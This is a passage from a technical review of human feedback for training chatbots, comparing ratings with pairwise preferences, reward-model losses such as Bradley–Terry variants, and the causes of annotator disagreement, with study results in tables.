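Ratings and preferences matched on 40.6% of comparisons and differed on 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% as the disagreement rate for people, but its tables show that figure for GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 comparisons.) The two formats picked opposite winners on only 14.2% of comparisons. On another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other didn't. When both formats produced a winner, though, they conflicted on about a third of comparisons, which is still a serious problem.

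Different people gave the ratings and the preferences, so some of the mismatch would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's preferences with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The baseline is imperfect because merged labels are less noisy than one person's, so they should agree more closely.

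In a follow-up, annotators rated both responses side by side from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the original one-at-a-time ratings on 58% of comparisons. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see two responses together. Noise could also produce this result, and they didn't repeat either format unchanged to rule that out.

The annotators' written explanations suggest that some people look for different things when they rate responses than when they compare them. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question and set a long list of rules. People who rated each response on its own checked the rules, and gave Response 1 a 4 and Response 2 a 2. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose Response 2, one because it managed to be a riddle while Response 1 was "kind of boring". The paper's abstract describes nearly the opposite pattern,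 with people favouring accuracy when they compare, so it is unclear which qualities each format favours in general.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people rate responses and choose between them. Their 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 comparisons from HH-RLHF, half from its "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part. Two annotators judged each comparison. They rated each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, they either chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither.

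Agreement between annotators was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating applies to a single response and a preference to the difference between two. When Dsouza and Kovatchev reduced both formats to a choice of A, B or neither, kappa was 0.38 for the converted ratings and 0.40 for the direct preferences.

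Each person's converted ratings matched their own preferences on 60% of comparisons and contradicted them on 12%. On the full data, kappa is 0.50 between one person's answers in the two formats and only about 0.4 between two people using the same format, so changing the person mattered more than changing the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within a format, but that is true only after they remove comparisons on which the two annotators were far apart. Removing those comparisons automatically raises agreement within a format, as it did for HelpSteer2-Preference.

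The ambiguous items also differed between the two formats. An item counted as ambiguous if its annotators' labels were at least three points apart, which was true of about 10% of ratings and 13% of preferences. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would be complete overlap and chance would give a little over 0.1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item.

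Changing the question should change which items look hard, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. With only two annotators, one careless answer can make an item ambiguous, so the sets of ambiguous items might overlap little even if the same format were repeated. Ratings and preferences also define disagreement differently. If one annotator rates two responses 5 and 4, and the other rates them 2 and 1, they are three points apart on both responses but agree about which is better.

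Ratings and preferences appear to agree much more closely in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the merged preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of the strong preferences came with a rating gap of three or four points.

Converting ratings to preferences by subtraction loses information mostly when the ratings are tied. Response 2 had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of comparisons and Response 1 in 33.9%, leaving about 27% tied. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of those ties, so subtraction would have discarded a usable preference in about 12% of all comparisons. In another 7.4%, the ratings differed but the merged preference was zero, probably because annotators' opposing preferences cancelled out.

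### Why the results differ

| | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the two formats | Different people | Same people, at different times | Same people, in one task |
| Labels compared | Merged | Individual | Merged, without outliers |
| Tie option for preferences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 60% | At most 80% |
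| Tie in only one format | 45.0% | 28% | About 20% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% | Not reported |

The HelpSteer2 annotators chose between two responses just after rating them, with both in view. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that people answer consistently within one task, but much weaker evidence that ratings collected alone would predict preferences collected alone, which is what matters for a dataset that contains only ratings.

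Merging labels also helps, because averaging cancels some of each person's noise. Dsouza and Kovatchev's individual labels correlated at 0.55 across formats. If every label were the same underlying quality plus independent noise, averaging three people's labels would raise the correlation to $3 \times 0.55 / (1 + 2 \times 0.55) \approx 0.79$. Removing outliers could raise it further. But Bansal and colleagues also merged labels and found the worst match of the three, so merging can't be the whole explanation.

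Their treatment of ties probably matters more. When they measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same when comparing formats, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 both became 6 and counted as a tie. The crowdworkers also gave many responses the top score of 7, so they could not rate a better response any higher. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a tie could arise only when several annotators' preferences were merged.

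The responses in Bansal and colleagues' study may also have been harder to tell apart, because they all came from one small model. Among pairs where neither format produced a tie, the average rating gap was 1.58 points when the formats agreed and 1.28 when they conflicted, so the conflicts tended to involve closer pairs.

No study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Some of the mismatch surely comes from people changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged comparisons again in a second session, using the same format. They did not choose the same side for 26% of their "much better" preferences and 41% of their "slightly better" ones, including switches to "about the same".

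### Is comparing easier and more reliable?

Many researchers collect preferences because they expect people to compare more easily and consistently than they rate. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers each. They randomly assigned each person to give numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

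| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers | Median time comparing | Median time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
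| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing did better on every task. The gap was by far the largest for distances between cities, where people may know which distance is longer without having any idea of the number. The last two tasks are the most like judging chatbot responses. They have no right answers, so "error" there means disagreement between people, and the advantage of comparing shrinks to five and two points. Comparing was also faster, though each pair requires one answer instead of two numbers.

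*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical test and found that direct comparisons have a different distribution from ratings converted into comparisons. Extra noise in the ratings would be enough to cause this difference, so the result doesn't prove that people judge different qualities in the two formats.

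Comparison has clearer support in two studies of other material. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), annotators saw four terms at a time and picked the most and least positive. The results were as reliable as those from ten ratings per term and took less than a third as many annotations, though each annotation covered four terms.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both preferences and ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. The design favoured preferences because each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once. However, Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for preferences when they equalised the number of judgments.

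The results for text are less impressive. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
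| Choose the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking annotators only to choose the better translation hardly improved their agreement, though it cost about a third less than asking them to mark errors. They agreed most when they saw both translations and examined each one closely, which resembles the HelpSteer2 procedure of rating both responses before choosing.

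Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences between chatbot responses are easier or less ambiguous to give than ratings. Wang and colleagues report a higher final kappa for preferences (0.878) than for the original HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings (0.791), but they calculated the preference figure after removing every comparison with a merged label of zero. Speed and the ability to separate close pairs are therefore stronger reasons to compare chatbot responses, rather than rate them, than better agreement between annotators.

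Even the speed advantage of comparisons may depend on the task. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, argue that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that a few are enough for a rough idea of quality. They recommend starting with ratings, then using comparisons to separate the best candidates.

Neither ratings nor preferences are perfectly stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator often gives similar prompts and responses scores that differ by at least 15 points. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the times the researcher secretly swapped their preference.

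Comparing responses directly can also exaggerate unimportant differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the response that an LLM judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped about 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of the results based on separate scores. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Ratings may be more robust here partly because they are less sensitive, which would also make them miss small real improvements. The experiment used only LLM judges, so people may behave differently.

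### The test can favour the training format

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the choice of format affects how good a chatbot appears to be. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. Annotators judged the winners against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating them separately. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate:

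| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Preferences | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on preferences seemed to help twice as much as training on ratings when people compared responses, but this advantage disappeared when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the matching training format, but the human results support this only for comparisons. When people rated responses, the rating-trained model led by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance because a win rate over 553 prompts has a standard error of up to two points. Counting ties as half a win also pulls win rates towards 50%, which can hide real differences when people rate responses.

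The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. In a version of the experiment with smaller reward models, when GPT-3.5 rated the responses, those selected by the rating-trained model had a win rate of 47.7% against DaVinci-003, compared with 42.0% for those selected by the comparison-trained model. When GPT-3.5 compared responses instead, the win rates were 43.9% and 47.3%. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so a reward model that had learned its quirks in one format would naturally do well when GPT-3.5 judged in the same format.

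The difference doesn't seem to come from the training loss. Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences and trained both reward models with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained on converted ratings still did better than the other when GPT-3.5 rated responses (46% to 42%) and worse when GPT-3.5 compared them (45% to 47.3%).

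## Do reward models learn better from ratings, preferences or both?

When NVIDIA's researchers trained reward models on ratings and on preferences for the same responses, the two formats worked about equally well. A model trained first on ratings and then on preferences did slightly better than models trained on only one. The preferences also recorded how strongly annotators favored one response over the other, and how a reward model uses that strength seems to matter about as much as the choice of format.

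### Four ways to train on a label

A regression reward model learns to predict ratings directly. If $r$ is its score for a response and $a$ is the rating, then

$$\text{loss} = (r - a)^2$$

NVIDIA's models use a scale from 0 to 4, so a response that annotators rated 4 out of 5 has a target of 3. Training raises the model's score for that response if it is 2.5 and lowers it if it is 3.5. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such target and always pushes the preferred response's score further above the other's.

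Two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss use preference strength. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m$ for the strength, from 1 to 3:

$$\text{regular: } -\log \sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference.

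Suppose annotators judge one response much better than the other, so $m = 3$, and the reward model ranks them correctly but scores the better one only one point higher. The regular loss is $-\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.31$. The margin loss is $-\log \sigma(1 - 3) \approx 2.13$, which equals the regular loss for a model that scores the better response two points lower than the other. The scaled loss is $3 \times 0.313 \approx 0.94$.

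These numbers make the margin loss look more than twice as demanding as the scaled one. But training responds to the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it falls as the gap widens, and at this point the two slopes are almost the same:

| Loss, for strength 3 | Slope when the model is wrong by 3 | Slope when right by 1 | Slope when right by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
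| Scaled | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart after the model has the order right, until the gap is well beyond 3. The scaled loss pushes only weakly once the order is clearly right, but pushes nearly three times as hard as the margin loss when the model has a strong preference backwards. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin loss could disturb predictions that are already correct, and this concern applies most to the last column.

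The scaled loss is equivalent to counting a "much better" label three times. If the four labels in the photosynthesis record (−1, −1, −2 and +1) all entered training separately, Response 1 would have a weight of 4 (1 + 1 + 2) and Response 2 a weight of 1. The best-fitting probability that Response 1 is preferred would be 0.80, instead of 0.75 with the unscaled loss. A reward model trained this way estimates a vote weighted by strength of preference rather than the share of annotators who prefer a response.

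### Ratings against preferences, on the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference allowed a fair test because its annotators rated and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety, maths and code.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five rated qualities | 92.4 |
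| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then regular Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley–Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with weights extrapolated | 94.1 |
| Written justification, then a verdict | 88.1 |
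| Verdict only | 90.0 |

To produce the 94.1 model, the researchers multiplied the change in weights between the regression stage and the scaled stage by 1.52.

The direct preferences improved the two-stage model more than extra training alone would explain. When Wang and colleagues instead used preferences converted from the ratings in the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. The gain from direct preferences fits the finding that annotators often prefer one of two responses they have rated equally.

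The order of the stages matters too. Training with Bradley–Terry first and regression second gave only 92.2. A Bradley–Terry model's scores can fall in any range (the 94.1 model's ran from −33.5 to 2.7), so the regression stage starts with very large errors against targets between 0 and 4.

The last two rows of the table come from models that read both responses together and write out which is better. Training them to reproduce annotators' reasons before the verdict made them less accurate than training on the verdict alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than with annotators' written reasons. They also caution that they had only about 6,600 comparisons with justifications, which annotators wrote in no set format.

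### How much do such small gaps show?

The 0.3-point gap between helpfulness regression and scaled Bradley–Terry is too small to show that either is better. With 2,985 test comparisons and accuracy near 93%, each score has a standard error of about half a point, although testing both models on the same comparisons makes the estimate of the gap somewhat more precise. Wang and colleagues also retrained the model that scored 93.7 after removing 42 of its roughly 10,000 prompts because they shared a phrase with RewardBench. Its score fell to 93.3, a larger change than the gap between training on ratings and training on preferences.

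The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which models to report. For each kind of training, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the one that scored highest. The best of up to a dozen noisy scores is usually too high. The extrapolated model had a further advantage because they tried 28 factors before choosing 1.52, so its extra 0.4 points are the least convincing in the table.

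The advantage of the scaled loss over the regular one is harder to dismiss, at 1.2 points for models trained from scratch and 1.0 for models that began with regression. Among the models trained from scratch, the one with the scaled loss scored about three points higher than the one with the regular loss on both safety and difficult chat comparisons, but two points lower on maths and code.

Cleaning the labels made about as much difference as changing the loss. When Wang and colleagues kept the comparisons with widely scattered labels, the two-stage model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every label instead of the three closest to each other, it fell to 92.3. RewardBench has fixed answers, so this result supports filtering only for training models to match such answers. It can't show whether the discarded labels recorded real differences in taste.

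If reward models are about equally accurate with either format, developers can choose based on how they will use the scores. Regression scores have a fixed scale, where 0 is unhelpful and 4 is perfectly helpful, so developers can discard every training example below some threshold. A Bradley–Terry score of −15 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Is preference strength worth using?

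*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the Bradley–Terry model is not necessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-$n$ selection, where a winning margin of 0.1 and one of 10 lead to the same choice. But in reinforcement learning the size of the gap matters, because the algorithm changes a response's probability more when its score is further from the others.

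The strength of a preference can also help a model rank responses correctly. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared them.

The margin and scaled losses require developers to decide in advance how much "much better" should count. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model learn this from the data. Thresholds divide the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each preference label. Suppose gaps between −0.5 and 0.5 are ties, "slightly better" covers 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "much better" covers anything above 3, with matching intervals for negative gaps. The annotator perceives the true gap plus logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and reports the label for the interval it falls in. If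 the true gap is 1, the annotator says "slightly better" with probability 24%, "better" with 26% and "much better" with 12%, reports a tie with 20%, and prefers the other response with 18%. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared this with the margin loss, the scaled loss, and a loss that assigns each strength a fixed probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.65 for the weakest. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging their six results for each loss gives:

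| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Fixed probabilities | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds (symmetric) | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Learned thresholds performed best overall, but ranked first in only seven of the twelve individual comparisons. Whether the margin or scaled loss did better depended heavily on the base model. After training on HelpSteer2, Llama scored 80.2 on RewardBench with the margin loss and 75.7 with the scaled loss, while Mistral scored 74.9 with the margin loss and 80.0 with the scaled loss. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six comparisons on RewardBench but lost to it in four of six on RM-Bench. NVIDIA's preference for the scaled loss may therefore not apply much beyond its 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

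The learned-threshold model also predicted preference strength fairly well. On 448 held-out comparisons, its prediction was within one level of the annotators' merged label 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues compare this with 48.7% for a margin model with thresholds fitted afterwards, but that is a weak baseline. Always predicting a tie would score about 55% if the test comparisons resemble HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole.

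Their claim about the severity of errors needs similar care. When the learned-threshold model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.5 points, against 3.8 for regular Bradley–Terry. But the researchers add a penalty that keeps the thresholds small, and smaller thresholds come with smaller scores. A half-point error on a compressed scale may be as serious as a larger error on a wider one. The number of errors is more informative, and it fell from 433 to 282.

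One of their robustness checks suggests that precise preference strengths matter little for this kind of test. When they shifted some or all of the training labels by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels.

### Inferring strength from other signals

Many datasets record which response annotators preferred but not how strongly. Kaufmann and colleagues propose ResponseRank, a method that infers that strength from other information, such as how quickly an annotator decided or how many annotators agreed. A fast choice often means a strong preference, but some people read faster than others and some responses take longer to read. The method therefore compares signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's choices.

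Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model so that its score gaps follow the same order. For two comparisons with gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, where the signal suggests that the first preference is stronger, the model assigns the order this probability:

$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2} + 1}$$

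The first fraction is the probability that the first comparison ranks highest of the three, and the second is the probability that the other real comparison ranks above the zero. The 1 in each denominator is $e^0$.

Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, and the reward model gives them reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. ResponseRank treats the faster choice as the stronger preference, so this ranking is correct. The model gives it a probability of 0.42, for a loss of 0.87. Swapping the gaps would raise the loss to 1.76. The regular Bradley–Terry losses add up to 0.64 either way, because the model still picks the right winner in both comparisons. With only one comparison in a group, ResponseRank reduces to the regular loss, so developers can mix in data that has no strength signal.

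Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, repeating each experiment 30 times with different splits of the data. Agreement among the four annotators worked best, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, by 3.0 points over regular Bradley–Terry and matching regular Bradley–Terry's accuracy with about 30% fewer comparisons. The annotators' own statements of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because it included the time MultiPref's annotators spent giving reasons and judging several qualities.

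It is a little surprising that stated preference strength helped so little, given the gains from the scaled loss in HelpSteer2-Preference. But the two signals differ in quality. MultiPref has two levels of strength and takes each label from one annotator, whereas NVIDIA averaged three annotators' judgments on a three-level scale.

Merging labels by majority vote removes the difference between a unanimous comparison and a three-to-one split. The agreement experiment recovered accuracy by giving the model information about which comparisons were unanimous and which were split. ResponseRank still treats a split as a weak preference that everyone shares, so it can't represent three people who strongly prefer one response and a fourth who strongly prefers the other.

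### Adding absolute judgments to preferences

Two other projects supplement or replace preferences with judgments of single responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model score each response with a digit from 1 to 9. The model's probabilities for the nine digits form a distribution, and training raises the probability that the chosen response's digit is higher than the rejected one's. The researchers then added labels of "bad", "normal" or "good" for each response, which steer its score towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9.

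People supplied detailed quality labels for role-playing conversations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these and general preference data averaged 70.2 across four measures, versus 68.1 without the quality labels and 66.3 for regular Bradley–Terry. However, three of the measures check whether the model's top or bottom choice has the right quality label, which favours a model trained on such labels. On the fourth, ordinary preference accuracy, the quality labels added 1.4 points. Results were mixed on general benchmarks, where an AI model had produced most of the labels. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 1.2 points on one test of correctness and lost 2.4 on RewardBench.

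In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped preferences altogether. They used a language model to extract yes-or-no judgments, such as "clarity: yes", from the feedback that annotators had written about individual HelpSteer3 responses. They kept only criteria that appeared in similar form in every annotator's feedback, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. The resulting reward model takes a prompt, a response and a criterion, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

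| Training on the same prompts and responses | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many criteria, tested with "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many criteria, tested with one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The second row compares ratings and preferences most directly, and a crude yes-or-no rating did slightly better. The larger lead in the last row comes partly from giving the model a description of what each part of the test measures, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't receive. The results also depend on which Bradley–Terry model is used as the baseline. One trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference's English comparisons scored 73.7 on JudgeBench, higher than the scores in both middle rows.

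### Does it help to write a critique first?

The reward models above that score a response directly are called scalar reward models. A generative reward model writes a critique of the response before scoring it. In the justification experiment in HelpSteer2-Preference, the model copied annotators' reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference instead used reinforcement learning, so the model could develop whatever critiques led to the right scores.

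Their best generative models scored 84.2 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, against 82.4 and 73.7 for the best scalar ones. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the results to 85.5 and 78.6. Those headline figures come from models trained on different parts of the dataset. Matching the training data gives a less even picture:

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
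|---|---|---|---|---|
| English comparisons | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement on RM-Bench comes from maths and code. With the full dataset, accuracy rose from 82.7 to 91.4 on maths and from 66.1 to 75.0 on code, but stayed level on chat (73.6 and 73.7). With the multilingual data, accuracy on chat fell by nine points. Working through a problem before judging it obviously helps when the answer is right or wrong, but there is no sign in these results that it helps with the more subjective aspects of helpfulness.

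The critiques may not explain all of the improvement, even for maths and code. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the generative ones started from a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason step by step. Wang and colleagues tried and failed to train a generative reward model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

A single judgment with a written critique also takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, and using 32 critiques multiplies that again. Reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of responses, so the researchers consider generative models much less practical for this and better suited to small evaluations.

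### What happens to the chatbot?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, chatbots performed about equally well with all three Bradley–Terry losses. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Chatbots trained with the regular, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with uncertainty of nearly three points either way.

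The format of the data mattered more. DPO on preferences converted from ratings scored 47.7 on Arena Hard. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of user requests, it scored 32.6, compared with 40.4 for DPO on direct preferences. Neither kind of data improved on the original chatbot's 55.7 on Arena Hard, so these results are better evidence against converting ratings to preferences than for using DPO on preferences.

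The training algorithm had by far the largest effect. With the 94.1 reward model, the policy reached 58.6 using proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 85.0 using REINFORCE. This 26-point gap is much larger than the one- and two-point gaps between reward models.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept REINFORCE but changed the reward model. Using a scalar reward model trained on English preferences raised a Llama policy's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard and from 52.5 to 60.0 on WildBench, a broader set of real requests. The older HelpSteer2 reward model, trained on both ratings and preferences, had raised the Arena Hard score to 80.7. Preferences alone therefore beat the combination here, but the newer experiment also used several times as many comparisons, a newer base model and different prompts for the policy.

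Some of the 87.0 on Arena Hard may also reflect style. On RM-Bench, the English reward model preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, but its policy reached only 69.8 on Arena Hard. An LLM judge scores Arena Hard, and such judges also tend to favour longer responses, so a reward model with the same bias could raise a chatbot's score without making it correspondingly more helpful to people.

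The yes-or-no judgments in RLBFF also produced a better policy than preferences did. On a harder version of Arena Hard, they raised Qwen3-32B's score from 44.0 to 55.6, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences raised it to 47.5. But the reward model was generative for the yes-or-no judgments and scalar for the preferences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

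## When annotators disagree, is it error or taste?

Disagreement comes from both error and taste, and nobody has measured the proportions well. When researchers read comparisons on which annotators had clearly split, they usually found a difference between the responses that sensible people could judge either way. But people who judge the same comparison twice change their minds so often that noise alone could produce a similar number of splits.

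*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues against calling every split between annotators a disagreement, because the word implies that only one side can be right. Four sources of variation matter most for helpfulness preferences. The last three examples come from real comparisons.

| Source | Example | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip by one annotator | Someone misses a false statement in the final paragraph | Asking the same person again |
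| An unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes the software, the other plays the part | Rewriting the prompt |
| A difference of taste | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? One response runs to 356 words, the other to 53 | Nothing, if the taste is stable |
| A difference of knowledge | Asked how to find a generator of a mathematical group, a response offers a method for finding prime numbers | Telling both annotators the missing fact |

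Most datasets record one label per person per comparison, so all four sources look the same in the data.

### What annotators split over

For *Diverging Preferences*, the main study of these splits, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including comparisons that the HelpSteer2 release had left out. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Preferences diverged in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

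The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because MultiPref's annotators chose between the responses directly, while Zhang and colleagues worked out HelpSteer2's preferences from ratings, counting a one-point gap as a slight preference.

The researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 comparisons from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

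| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
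| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. On the necklace question, for example, one reader wants to know what to consider, and another wants a quick answer. Other disagreements are about aesthetic taste, such as which of two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better. Refusals are a much more common cause in MultiPref than in the other dataset, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF.

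Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their examples make it hard to believe that all dissent is noise, but the frequencies are less certain than their conclusion suggests. With 100 comparisons, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The percentages in each column add up to about 160%, so many comparisons have several possible causes, and it is unknown which one caused the disagreement. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when they had to name exactly the same set of causes. A measure that gives partial credit was 0.68 and 0.62.

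The list also has no category for annotators' own mistakes. "Errors" means errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace comparison, a coder would still see a long answer and a short one, and could reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. The researchers coded only comparisons with diverging preferences, so the coding doesn't show whether length differences are less common where annotators agreed.

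### How much could be noise?

The best way to check for slips is to ask people the same question again. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 comparisons a second time, they made the same choice in 68% of them. Each participant judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries both times, so differences between people can't explain the changed choices.

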